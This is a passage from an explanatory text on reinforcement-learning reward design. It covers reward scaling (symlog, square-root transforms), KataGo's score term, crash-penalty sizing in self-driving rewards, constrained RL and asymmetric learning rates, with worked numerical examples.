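When outcomes are random, the network learns an average of compressed values, which can change how it ranks actions. For example, if one action always gives 100 points and another gives 250 points half the time and nothing otherwise, the second has the higher average, 125 points. But the agent prefers the first, because h(100) is 10.05 and half of h(250) is 8.67. For tasks with random outcomes, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that the estimates converge under certain assumptions.

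Their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, using the same settings for every game. It also had the human demonstrations, a discount factor γ of 0.999 and an extra term to keep training stable, so the result doesn't show how much the square root contributed. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the same function with a different algorithm, A3C, to train on raw scores.

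DreamerV3 uses a logarithm, which compresses more strongly. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025, introduced this agent. It learns a model that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow, then practises inside that model. The aim was to use the same settings for very different kinds of tasks, from Atari to Minecraft, so the model has to cope with rewards of any size. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the function, called symlog, and its inverse:

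symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

A reward of 1,600 becomes ln 1,601, or 7.4. The function hardly changes rewards close to zero, so 0.1 becomes 0.095. The table compares the three methods.

| Points | Clipped | Square root | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,999 | 13.8 |

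Neither function keeps numbers between −1 and 1. The square-root function hardly compresses very large numbers any further, because above about 10,000 its 0.01z term is larger than the square-root term. Symlog continues to compress them, and maps a million to less than 14.

The problem with averages is also greater with a logarithm. Suppose a situation gives 1,600 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 800. On the symlog scale, 1,600 becomes 7.38 and 0 stays 0, so a network trained to minimise squared errors on that scale will predict their average, 3.69, which converts back to 39 points. The error disappears if the network can predict from the screen which outcome is coming.

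Researchers still use all of these methods. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and +1, much as DQN did in 2013, but reports the raw game scores. It also adds a shaping bonus scaled to the average size of the clipped rewards, so that the bonus stays in proportion in games where points are rare. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn a model of the game, and lists symlog targets among the features that keep its training stable.

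### Winning by half a point in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a board, and each scores a point for every position they occupy or surround. The second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the player with more points wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way.

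In Go, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss amounts to clipping the final margin. This doesn't change the objective, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. Clipping the score does change the task in Ms. Pac-Man, where the goal is to score as many points as possible.

Rewarding a Go program with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, affects how it plays once the result is nearly certain. If the probability of winning is p, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Suppose one move wins 99.0% of the time, usually by about 20 points, and another wins 99.2% of the time, usually by about 2. Their values are 0.980 and 0.984, so the program should give up about 18 points to raise its chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, though errors in the network's estimates can easily hide a difference that small. If both moves are certain to win, their values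 are equal and the reward doesn't favor the larger win. Moves that give away points look careless to a human opponent, but they don't lower the program's expected reward. The size of a certain loss doesn't affect the reward either.

The moves aren't random even then. These programs search possible continuations, and they examine a move more often if its estimated value is high or the network's policy already favours it. Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that if all the values are the same, the search divides its effort roughly in proportion to the policy's preferences. The program then falls back on its usual moves.

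### A small reward for the margin

Wu's paper introduces KataGo, a Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does but also receives some reward for the score margin. Wu added this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The stronger player then begins so far behind that, if only winning is rewarded, the expected reward may barely differ from one move to another.

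If x is the final margin in points, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is the usual +1 or −1. In the second part, b is the width of the board (19 on a full-size one) and c sets how much the margin matters. Wu started training with c at 0.5 and reduced it to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent curve is steep in the middle and flattens on both sides, and the factor 2/π keeps it between −1 and 1. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the margin, so the curve is steepest there.

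Suppose the margins in the earlier example are exactly 20.5 and 2.5 points, and the expected margin x₀ is 11.5. With c at 0.4, the score term is 0.225 higher for the larger win, while the reward for winning is only 0.004 higher for the smaller one, so KataGo chooses the larger win.

The flattening is meant to discourage gambling for a huge win. Finishing 5 points above the expected margin adds 0.066, and finishing 50 points above it adds 0.31, less than five times as much. Wu's stated aim was to encourage simple, likely improvements in the score without giving too much weight to unlikely large gains or losses.

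The score term can add or subtract at most 0.4, so the total lies between −1.4 and 1.4, and a certain win always beats a certain loss. But the program may accept a slightly higher risk of losing for the chance to win by more. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so gaining 5 points near the expected margin is worth about as much as raising the winning chance by 3.3 percentage points. In a close game, this trade-off is a real disadvantage for a player who cares only about winning.

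Wu doesn't report a test of KataGo with and without the score term, so its effect on playing strength is unknown. He suggests that it gives the program something to learn from in games that are already won or lost, which KataGo plays to the end instead of resigning. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each position on the board. Without those predictions, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The speedup from these predictions is separate from any effect of the score term, and the program would get it even if its only reward were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

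## How large a penalty for a crash in self-driving cars

In Go, the worst possible result is a loss, so a minimum reward of −1 describes it exactly. A self-driving car can do much worse than fail to arrive, and the designer has to decide how much worse a crash is. The agent then weighs that penalty against time and completed trips.

Suppose a car gets +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. The break-even crash probability is then one half, so a car that crashes on 49 trips out of 100 still has a higher expected reward for driving than for staying parked.

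Driving is worthwhile for the agent until it crashes on half its trips, but it may end up crashing much less often than that. Fewer crashes always raise its return, so it will avoid any crash it can avoid without losing reward elsewhere. But driving more safely usually takes time. If the agent makes ten decisions a second and each step carries a penalty of 0.001, waiting two seconds at a junction loses 0.02. Avoiding a 1% risk of crashing gains 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, because a crash turns a reward of +1 into −1. The agent should therefore wait up to two seconds to avoid that risk.

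If driving should pay only for a car that crashes less than once in a million trips, the crash penalty f and the arrival reward g have to satisfy

f/(g + f) = 0.999999, which gives f = 999,999 × g.

If a crash scores −1, the reward for arriving is then about 0.000001. The ratio is right, but the agent can hardly learn from the reward, because a first success changes the network's weights a million times less than a first crash does. In the falling-fruit game, shrinking rewards to just a thousandth of their usual size left the agent playing at random. Discounting at γ = 0.99, with ten steps a second, shrinks a reward two minutes away by another factor of about 170,000.

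Multiplying all the rewards by a million raises the arrival reward back to 1, but it also raises the crash penalty to a million, which is far too large for stable training. Clipping the penalty to −1 would make it equal in size to the arrival reward again, so the agent would again break even with a 50% chance of crashing.

### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what crash rates would be acceptable under published reward functions. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues, for a total of 19. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. In one of the ten, the cars couldn't collide, so the crash-rate analysis covered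 the other nine.

For each of the nine, they estimated the undiscounted return of three drives. In the first, the car arrives. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it never leaves its parking spot. These are five of the nine:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, about 1 point per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, −1 to 1 at each step | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
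| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71. That looks like a slip, because its own formula gives −2,342, which also fits the probability it reports.)

In seven of the nine, the drive that ends in a crash scores higher than the parked car. The second row shows how this can happen with rewards between −1 and 1. A car at the right speed and position earns +1 every tenth of a second, and a crash subtracts 1. An agent that crashes also loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the trip, which gives it a reason to avoid crashing, but it keeps the 600 points it has already earned.

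The other two reward functions do rank parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues computed the chance of arrival, p, at which driving and parking are equally good:

parked = p × arrival + (1 − p) × crash

For the intersection, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835, which is about five arrivals per crash. They converted this to a distance with

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

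where the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. The turn is only about 20 metres long, so driving pays for any car that manages 0.11 km between collisions. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the distance is 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. This gives about 75,000 km per collision for a sober teenager and about 2,000 km for a drunk one. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. On trips of 10 km, a designer who wants driving to score higher only if the car is at least as safe as the sober teenager would have to make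 the penalty for a crash about 7,500 times as large as the reward for an arrival.

The estimates rely heavily on guesses about speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine comes from a racing game, where real crash rates aren't a fair standard. The figure for the crowd also assumes a collision at walking pace, and the penalty grows with the square of the speed. At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 45 km per collision, which is much higher but still far below 2,000.

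The audit also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving as well as its results. One penalised lane changes, for example, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that the audit studied closely, and none of the eight separated its rewards for style from the real goal or discussed whether they were safe, as potential-based shaping is. Only one of the ten fully stated its rewards, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

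All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This probably explains some of the low crash penalties, because a penalty that works well in training can be very different from one that reflects how bad a crash is.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead, so that nobody has to invent weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small changes in the risk of death. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a fatal crash should count 580,000 times as much as an arrival. Existing public policy therefore implies a ratio of roughly a million for deaths, but not for minor damage.

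### Prices in newer driving rewards

Some driving rewards from 2025 look no stricter, at least if one counts only the rewards for arriving and crashing and gives a parked car 0. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, so driving scores better than staying parked on average if more than one trip in three succeeds. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The success rate must then exceed 29% if all crashes are with vehicles, or 38% if all are with pedestrians or cyclists. Both designs also give rewards at every step, which could raise or lower these thresholds.

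*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) keeps rewards between −1 and 1, with +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. If every drive ended in either the goal or a penalty, driving would beat staying put only if the agent reached its goal more than 43% of the time. But these agents continue after a collision, so one that crashes once and then reaches its goal gets +0.25, still more than the 0 for staying put.

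A large crash penalty can still be small compared with the total reward for safe driving. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision penalty of around −3,000. If safe driving earned one point per step at ten steps a second, five minutes of it would offset the crash.

Two projects train agents with many collision penalties at once. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), agents receive a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second and C = 0.5, the penalty equals the reward for four waypoints. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the reward weights between agents during training and fixes them when the trained policy is used. The designer still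 has to choose a penalty, but can do so after seeing how the policy drives at several settings.

### Cars that refuse to move

A much larger crash penalty can produce a car that never crashes because it never moves. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated car that lost 100 points per collision. The car had a minimum speed above zero, partly because it could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still.

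In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway. In the left-turn task, it received −50 for a collision, 0 for not completing the manoeuvre, and 50 × e^(−steps/50) + 10 for completing it. When they raised the collision penalty to 1,000, the resulting agents often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

The paper gives no figures for that run, but the break-even formula makes the result unsurprising. Finishing in 50 steps is worth 28.4 points. With a penalty of 50, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 64%. With a penalty of 1,000, the chance must be above 97%. At that higher penalty, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would lose 23 points per attempt on average, so waiting is better. Waiting then stops it from improving, as happened with the agents that froze on the hidden path.

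Tang and colleagues kept the penalty at 50 and trained the agent to maximise the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. At the most cautious setting, it completed all 100 test merges without a collision in traffic like that used for training. In faster or denser traffic, it crashed in at most 1% of trials but completed only 1% to 7% of its merges, while an ordinary agent completed at least 95% and crashed in 1% to 5%. The same setting worked better for the left turn, where the cautious agent completed every trial without a crash, even in changed traffic. The ordinary agent crashed in 6% to 20% of left turns in changed traffic.

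Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic penalty would teach an inexperienced agent not to drive. They propose starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either approach could keep the agent from refusing to drive. Neither solves the problem of scale, because the penalty still ends up thousands of times the size of the arrival reward.

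A larger collision penalty does not reliably make an agent more cautious. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), agents had to steer around pillars. The researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each size, but the agents' distance from the pillars changed only partially and unreliably. A collision penalty applies only on contact, so the agent is not penalized for a near miss. Adding a reward term that works like a force pushing the agent away from obstacles produced a safety margin in every run.

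### One floor for every disaster

When rewards can't go below −1, any outcome that would otherwise score lower also gets −1. Suppose a car can either swerve into a parked van and certainly scrape it, or stay in its lane, with a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 40% chance of arriving safely. If both collisions score −1 and arrival scores +1, swerving has an expected reward of −1 and staying in the lane has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will stay in its lane.

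*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) has a flat floor of this kind, though not at −1. It scores each planned stretch of 3.2 seconds, and gives −5 if the car collides with anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. Smooth functions that stay in the range flatten out as well. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses

reward = 2 × 0.5^(x/x̄) − 1

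for quantities that should be small, where x̄ is the required value. The reward is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = x̄. At five times the required value it is −0.94, and at ten times it is −0.998, so doubling an already serious error costs only another 0.06.

Designers can vary the penalty with the severity of the crash. The 2026 self-play reward penalizes collisions more at higher speed, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a penalty proportional to the impact. But a small difference between penalties gives pedestrians little extra protection. If the rewards are −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian and +25 for arriving, an agent that maximizes only those rewards should accept up to an 87.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid a certain collision with a vehicle, assuming it arrives if it hits neither.

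Realistic differences between outcomes quickly use up the range from −1 to 1. If a death counts 1,000 times as much as a scratch, and a scratch 1,000 times as much as an arrival, then a death scores −1, a scratch −0.001 and an arrival 0.000001.

### A learned danger signal

Even a penalty of the right size can lose its effect. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a DQN agent learns mostly from recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid crashes, they disappear from its training data. The network then gradually forgets them, its value estimates drift, and the agent crashes again.

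In one demonstration, a player on a hill earns more the higher she stands but falls off if she goes too far. The best policy is simply to go up when she is below a certain height and down when she is above it. DQN soon found a good policy, but after more training it collapsed into always going up.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability, F, of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm stores the situations just before it in a permanent danger file. Half of the second network's training examples always come from that file, so it can't forget them. The agent's value estimates then move towards

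reward + γ × (best value in the next situation) − λ × F(next situation)

where λ (lambda), the fear factor, sets how much danger counts. The penalty now arrives before the crash, while the agent can still do something about it.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also raised scores in the three Atari games tested. The agent lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many as before in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it was trading lives for points in Seaquest, which would again mean accepting a penalty to gain a larger reward.

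The method also requires choosing how many steps before a catastrophe count as dangerous and how large to make the fear factor. Five steps were enough on the hill, but for an agent balancing a pole on a cart, five steps' warning sometimes came too late, so the researchers used 20. They set the fear factor to 40 on the hill, where no reward exceeds 1, and to 0.5 in the Atari games.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate danger model, intrinsic fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee is weak for driving because a car on an ordinary two-lane road is never more than a second or two from a possible collision, so ε can be large. The danger model must also be trained on catastrophes, which for cars means simulated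 ones. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the research on fear as a training signal.

### A limit instead of a price

A designer can also take crashes out of the reward and cap how often they happen. In the standard framework, the *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent still maximises its expected return, but only among policies whose expected cost is at most a limit d. If the cost is 1 for a trip with a crash and 0 for any other, d is the highest acceptable crash rate per trip.

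Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a common way of training such agents. The agent learns from reward − λ × cost, where λ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 trips, λ is 2 and η is 10. If the car crashes on 5% of its trips, λ rises to 2 + 10 × 0.04 = 2.4. If the car freezes, its crash rate drops to zero and λ, unlike a fixed penalty, falls by 0.1 per round until driving again yields more reward than staying still.

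So λ is still a penalty for crashes, but the algorithm finds its value. λ rises only until the crash rate meets the limit, so it needn't reach a million to enforce a limit of one in a million. It may stay small if driving safely takes little extra time.

Roy and colleagues also measured how hard it is to find the right penalties by hand. An agent in a small arena had to reach a goal while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes per rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, every penalty size enforced it, and several also let the agent navigate well. With the marker and lava rules, 2 of 49 combinations worked. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer search might have found some, but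 testing each combination takes a full training run.

Very small limits also make the multiplier slow to fall. With a limit of one in a million and the same η, a round in which 1% of trips end in a crash raises λ by 0.1, and undoing that takes about 10,000 rounds without a crash. A car that froze would stay frozen for a long time. Multipliers can also grow so large that they destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore scale the weights on the goal and the rules so that they add up to 1. If one rule then takes nearly all the weight, the goal gets almost none, just as it does with a fixed floor of −1. They solve this by making success at the main task another constraint. Work on such methods continues, for example in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

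Somebody still has to choose the limit, and Roy and colleagues accept that this can be hard to do by intuition. They mention a team that first trained an unconstrained agent to see what values were typical. Roy and colleagues instead count only whether an event happens, so that the limit is a frequency. A frequency such as one crash in a million trips is more useful to a regulator than a penalty of −0.75, because the regulator can compare it with the record of human drivers.

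The designer still has to decide what to count. Roy and colleagues measure the share of time steps on which an event occurs, so a car could improve its crash rate by driving more slowly so that each trip takes more steps. A limit per trip or per kilometre avoids this. Counting every crash as 1 also treats a scrape the same as a death, so each level of severity needs its own limit. A car that is within its limit gains nothing from being safer, whereas a penalty for each crash gives it a reason to avoid every one.

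A limit on the crash rate is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million trips, a tester needs about three million trips without a crash.

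## Learners that weigh good and bad outcomes unequally

A designer who wants a more cautious car can raise the penalty for a crash, but only until it reaches the limit of −1. They could instead leave the rewards alone and change how strongly the agent learns from good and bad surprises.

An ordinary agent multiplies every prediction error, δ (delta), by the same learning rate. An asymmetric one has two learning rates, α⁺ and α⁻. If V is its estimate of an option's value, the updates are

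V ← V + α⁺δ when δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ when δ is negative

Whether an outcome counts as good or bad depends on the sign of the prediction error, not the sign of the reward. A reward of 0.5 is bad for an agent that expected 0.8, and a reward of −0.5 is good for an agent that expected −1.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose an option pays +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The estimate V lies between those two numbers, so a win produces an error of 1 − V and a loss produces an error of −(1 + V). The estimate stops drifting when the average push up equals the average push down:

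pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻(1 + V)

Solving for V gives

V = (pα⁺ − (1 − p)α⁻)/(pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With equal learning rates, this is 2p − 1, the option's true average.

| Chance of +1 | Equal rates | α⁺ : α⁻ = 3:1 | α⁺ : α⁻ = 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.14 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Unequal rates have the same effect as multiplying the odds of winning by α⁺/α⁻. At 3:1, the agent values an even gamble at 0.5, which would be correct for an option that wins three times in four. Only the ratio affects where the estimate settles, though the sizes of the two rates affect how fast it settles and how much it fluctuates afterwards. If an option always pays the same, the error shrinks to zero and the ratio makes no difference to the final estimate.

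*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves a version that isn't limited to rewards of +1 and −1. The estimate converges to an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives unequal weight to outcomes above and below it.

Psychologists use the same rule to describe people. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as a model of choices among three options. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) discusses Bennett and Niv's suggestion that depression lowers the learning rate for good surprises but leaves the rate for bad ones unchanged or raises it. If the rate for good surprises fell to a third of the rate for bad ones, the estimate for an even gamble between −1 and 1 would drop from 0 to −0.5. Some methods for training language models also give wrong answers more weight than right ones.

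### Scarce and plentiful rewards

Biased estimates can help an agent choose better. In a 2010 conference abstract, *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer connected unequal learning to human tendencies such as loss aversion and optimism. In a 2013 paper with the same title, they simulated it on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with fixed but unknown odds of reward. Agents did better when they learned more from good surprises if rewards were scarce, and more from bad surprises if rewards were plentiful.

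The formula shows why. For example, the two options might win 10% and 20% of the time in one task, and 80% and 90% in another.

| α⁺ : α⁻ | Estimates at 10% and 20% | Gap | Estimates at 80% and 90% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −0.80 and −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3:1 | −0.50 and −0.14 | 0.36 | 0.85 and 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 1:3 | −0.93 and −0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 and 0.50 | 0.36 |

When wins are scarce, an agent that learns mostly from losses ends up with both estimates close to −1, where it can hardly tell them apart. Giving more weight to the rare wins raises the estimates. The gap between them is widest when wins and losses are weighted 6:1, which puts the estimates at −0.2 and +0.2. For the task with plentiful wins, the best ratio is 1:6. An agent can't pick the right ratio without knowing in advance how common wins are, so Cazé and van der Meer also proposed an algorithm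 that adjusts the ratio from experience.

The asymmetry doesn't change which of these options ranks first, because V rises with p at any ratio. But when it widens the gap between the estimates, it helps an agent that chooses partly at random to pick the better option more often. If the agent chooses in proportion to the exponential of five times each estimate, it picks the better of the two scarce options 73% of the time with equal rates, 86% with 3:1 and 60% with 1:3. Multiplying all the rewards by 1.8 would widen the gap about as much as the 3:1 ratio does, and making the choices less random would have a similar effect. Some of an asymmetric agent's advantage in any one task may therefore come from too much randomness in the agents it is compared with.

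### Caution without a larger penalty

When one option is riskier than another, unequal rates can change their ranking. An even gamble between +1 and −1 has the same average as a guaranteed 0, but an agent with a ratio of 1:3 values the gamble at −0.5, so it would prefer even a guaranteed −0.4.

Neuneier and Mihatsch used this effect to build a version of Q-learning in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), and published a fuller account in 2002. Their algorithm multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. The agent avoids risk when κ is positive and seeks it when κ is negative, while κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The ratios of 1:3 and 3:1 correspond to κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5. As κ approaches 1, the agent's policy approaches the one whose worst possible outcome is best.

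With κ = 0, the household robot should fetch the wine glass itself, instead of calling a person, if its chance of success is above 60%. With the same rewards, it tries only if that chance is above 82% when κ = 0.5, or above 33% when κ = −0.5. Adding a constant to all its rewards still doesn't change the threshold, because the prediction errors stay the same.

In the self-driving car example, κ spares the designer from shrinking the arrival reward to a millionth, but it moves the problem of scale from the rewards to the learning rates. With +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, a κ of 0.999998 makes driving worthwhile only for a car that crashes less than once in a million trips. The agent then multiplies every good surprise by 0.000002, so it would take a very long time to raise an estimate that had fallen too low. Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that their method converges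 for any κ strictly between −1 and 1, but the speed they can guarantee falls in proportion to 1 − |κ|. A higher learning rate only partly makes up for this.

The caution also builds up over long tasks, because the agent applies κ to the error at each step and not to the final return. Suppose an episode has 100 even gambles, each for +0.01 or −0.01, with no discounting. The total will usually be between −0.2 and +0.2. With κ = 0.5, the agent values each gamble at −0.005 and the whole episode at −0.5, the same as a single even gamble for +1 or −1.

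Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the algorithm on an artificial stock whose price moved between 1 and 2. The price tended to rise, but a sudden drop became more likely as it got higher. At each step, the agent held either cash or the stock, and it paid a fee to switch from cash into the stock. As κ rose, the agent bought the stock in fewer situations. At κ = 0.9 it invested in only five, and the worst-case policy never invested, because the price could always fall.

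They then started 10,000 simulated runs for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 from a price at which a crash was likely soon. The cautious policies had fewer losses and about the same gains. If the agent with κ = 0 had learned perfectly, its policy would have the highest possible average return, and no cautious policy could do better on average. So either the cautious policies gave up gains too small to notice, or the agent with κ = 0 hadn't quite found its best policy.

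### Many learners and a whole distribution

A single ratio gives one biased estimate. A group of learners with different ratios, all watching the same rewards, can record much more. These three options all have an average reward of zero:

| Option | Learner at 1:3 | Learner at 1:1 | Learner at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +0.1 ten times in eleven, −1 once | −0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |

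Only the ordinary learner in the middle can't distinguish the options. The other two learners' estimates for the third option are lopsided because its losses are rare and large. With enough learners, the estimates together describe the whole distribution of outcomes, an approach called *distributional reinforcement learning*. It lets an agent keep track of a rare catastrophe without building a fixed amount of caution into every estimate.

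Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe how variants of this method raised scores on the 57 Atari games. They think the scores rose because predicting the whole distribution gives a neural network a richer signal to learn from, which helps it form more useful internal representations of the game. They don't attribute the improvement to caution.

The same idea may describe part of the brain. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received random amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. This suggests that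 the neurons do not all share one expectation, because if they did, they should all switch from firing below baseline to firing above it at the same amount.

Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to switch at larger amounts, as the fixed-point formula would predict. Other researchers have since offered different explanations of these recordings, and some doubt that dopamine neurons encode a distribution at all. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* adds evidence from primate neurons that differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. Measuring these differences tests the learning rule more directly than measuring the spread of switching points.

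### Punishment as a penalty or as an input

All these agents receive good and bad feedback as a single number. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) gave a robot information about damage without including it in the reward.

The researchers simulated the arm of a small humanoid robot, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The arm had to bring its hand to within 10 millimetres of a target and received a reward only when it succeeded. Positions near the mechanical limits of a joint counted as potentially harmful. In one condition, the arm received a penalty there. In another, it received no penalty, but its neural network had an extra input between −1 and 1 for each joint. The input's size showed how close the joint was to a limit, and its sign showed which limit. The researchers tried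 four ways for the signal to grow near the limit and tuned the settings separately for each.

An arm with neither penalty nor extra inputs ended training with an average error of 39 millimetres, and its errors during training added up to 1.17 metres. These are the results for the other two conditions:

| How the signal grows | Final error, penalty | Final error, inputs | Training error, penalty | Training error, inputs |
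|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the limit | 36 mm | 48 mm | 1.43 m | 1.49 m |
| Linearly | 33 mm | 33 mm | 1.35 m | 1.23 m |
| Abrupt exponential | 36 mm | 27 mm | 1.69 m | 1.15 m |
| Smooth exponential | 24 mm | 32 mm | 1.99 m | 1.12 m |

The final errors didn't differ significantly from those of the plain arm. During training, though, the penalty slowed learning in all four versions. With the two exponential signals, the extra inputs reduced the training error by 32% and 44% compared with the penalty. The extra inputs' improvement over the plain arm was small enough that it could be due to chance.

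In three of the four versions, the arm with the penalty spent more of its training near the joint limits than the plain arm did, probably because it took longer to learn to reach. After training, the arm with the smooth exponential penalty had less than half the plain arm's exposure to the limits. The inputs had no comparable effect. There is little reason to expect one, since an arm that gets no penalty for straining a joint benefits from avoiding the strain only when that helps it reach the target.

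The learning algorithm may have made the penalty less effective. Its value network learns from all prediction errors, but its separate policy network learns only from positive ones, as if its α⁻ were zero. If the arm is penalized for a harmful movement, the policy doesn't shift away from that movement. The penalty can only lower the value estimates, so that a harmless movement later produces a positive error. The algorithm also changes the policy more when a positive error is large compared with the usual spread of errors. Frequent penalties could widen that spread and so shrink the policy change after each success. Agents whose policies also learn from negative errors might handle the same penalty better.

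### Separate predictions for reward and punishment

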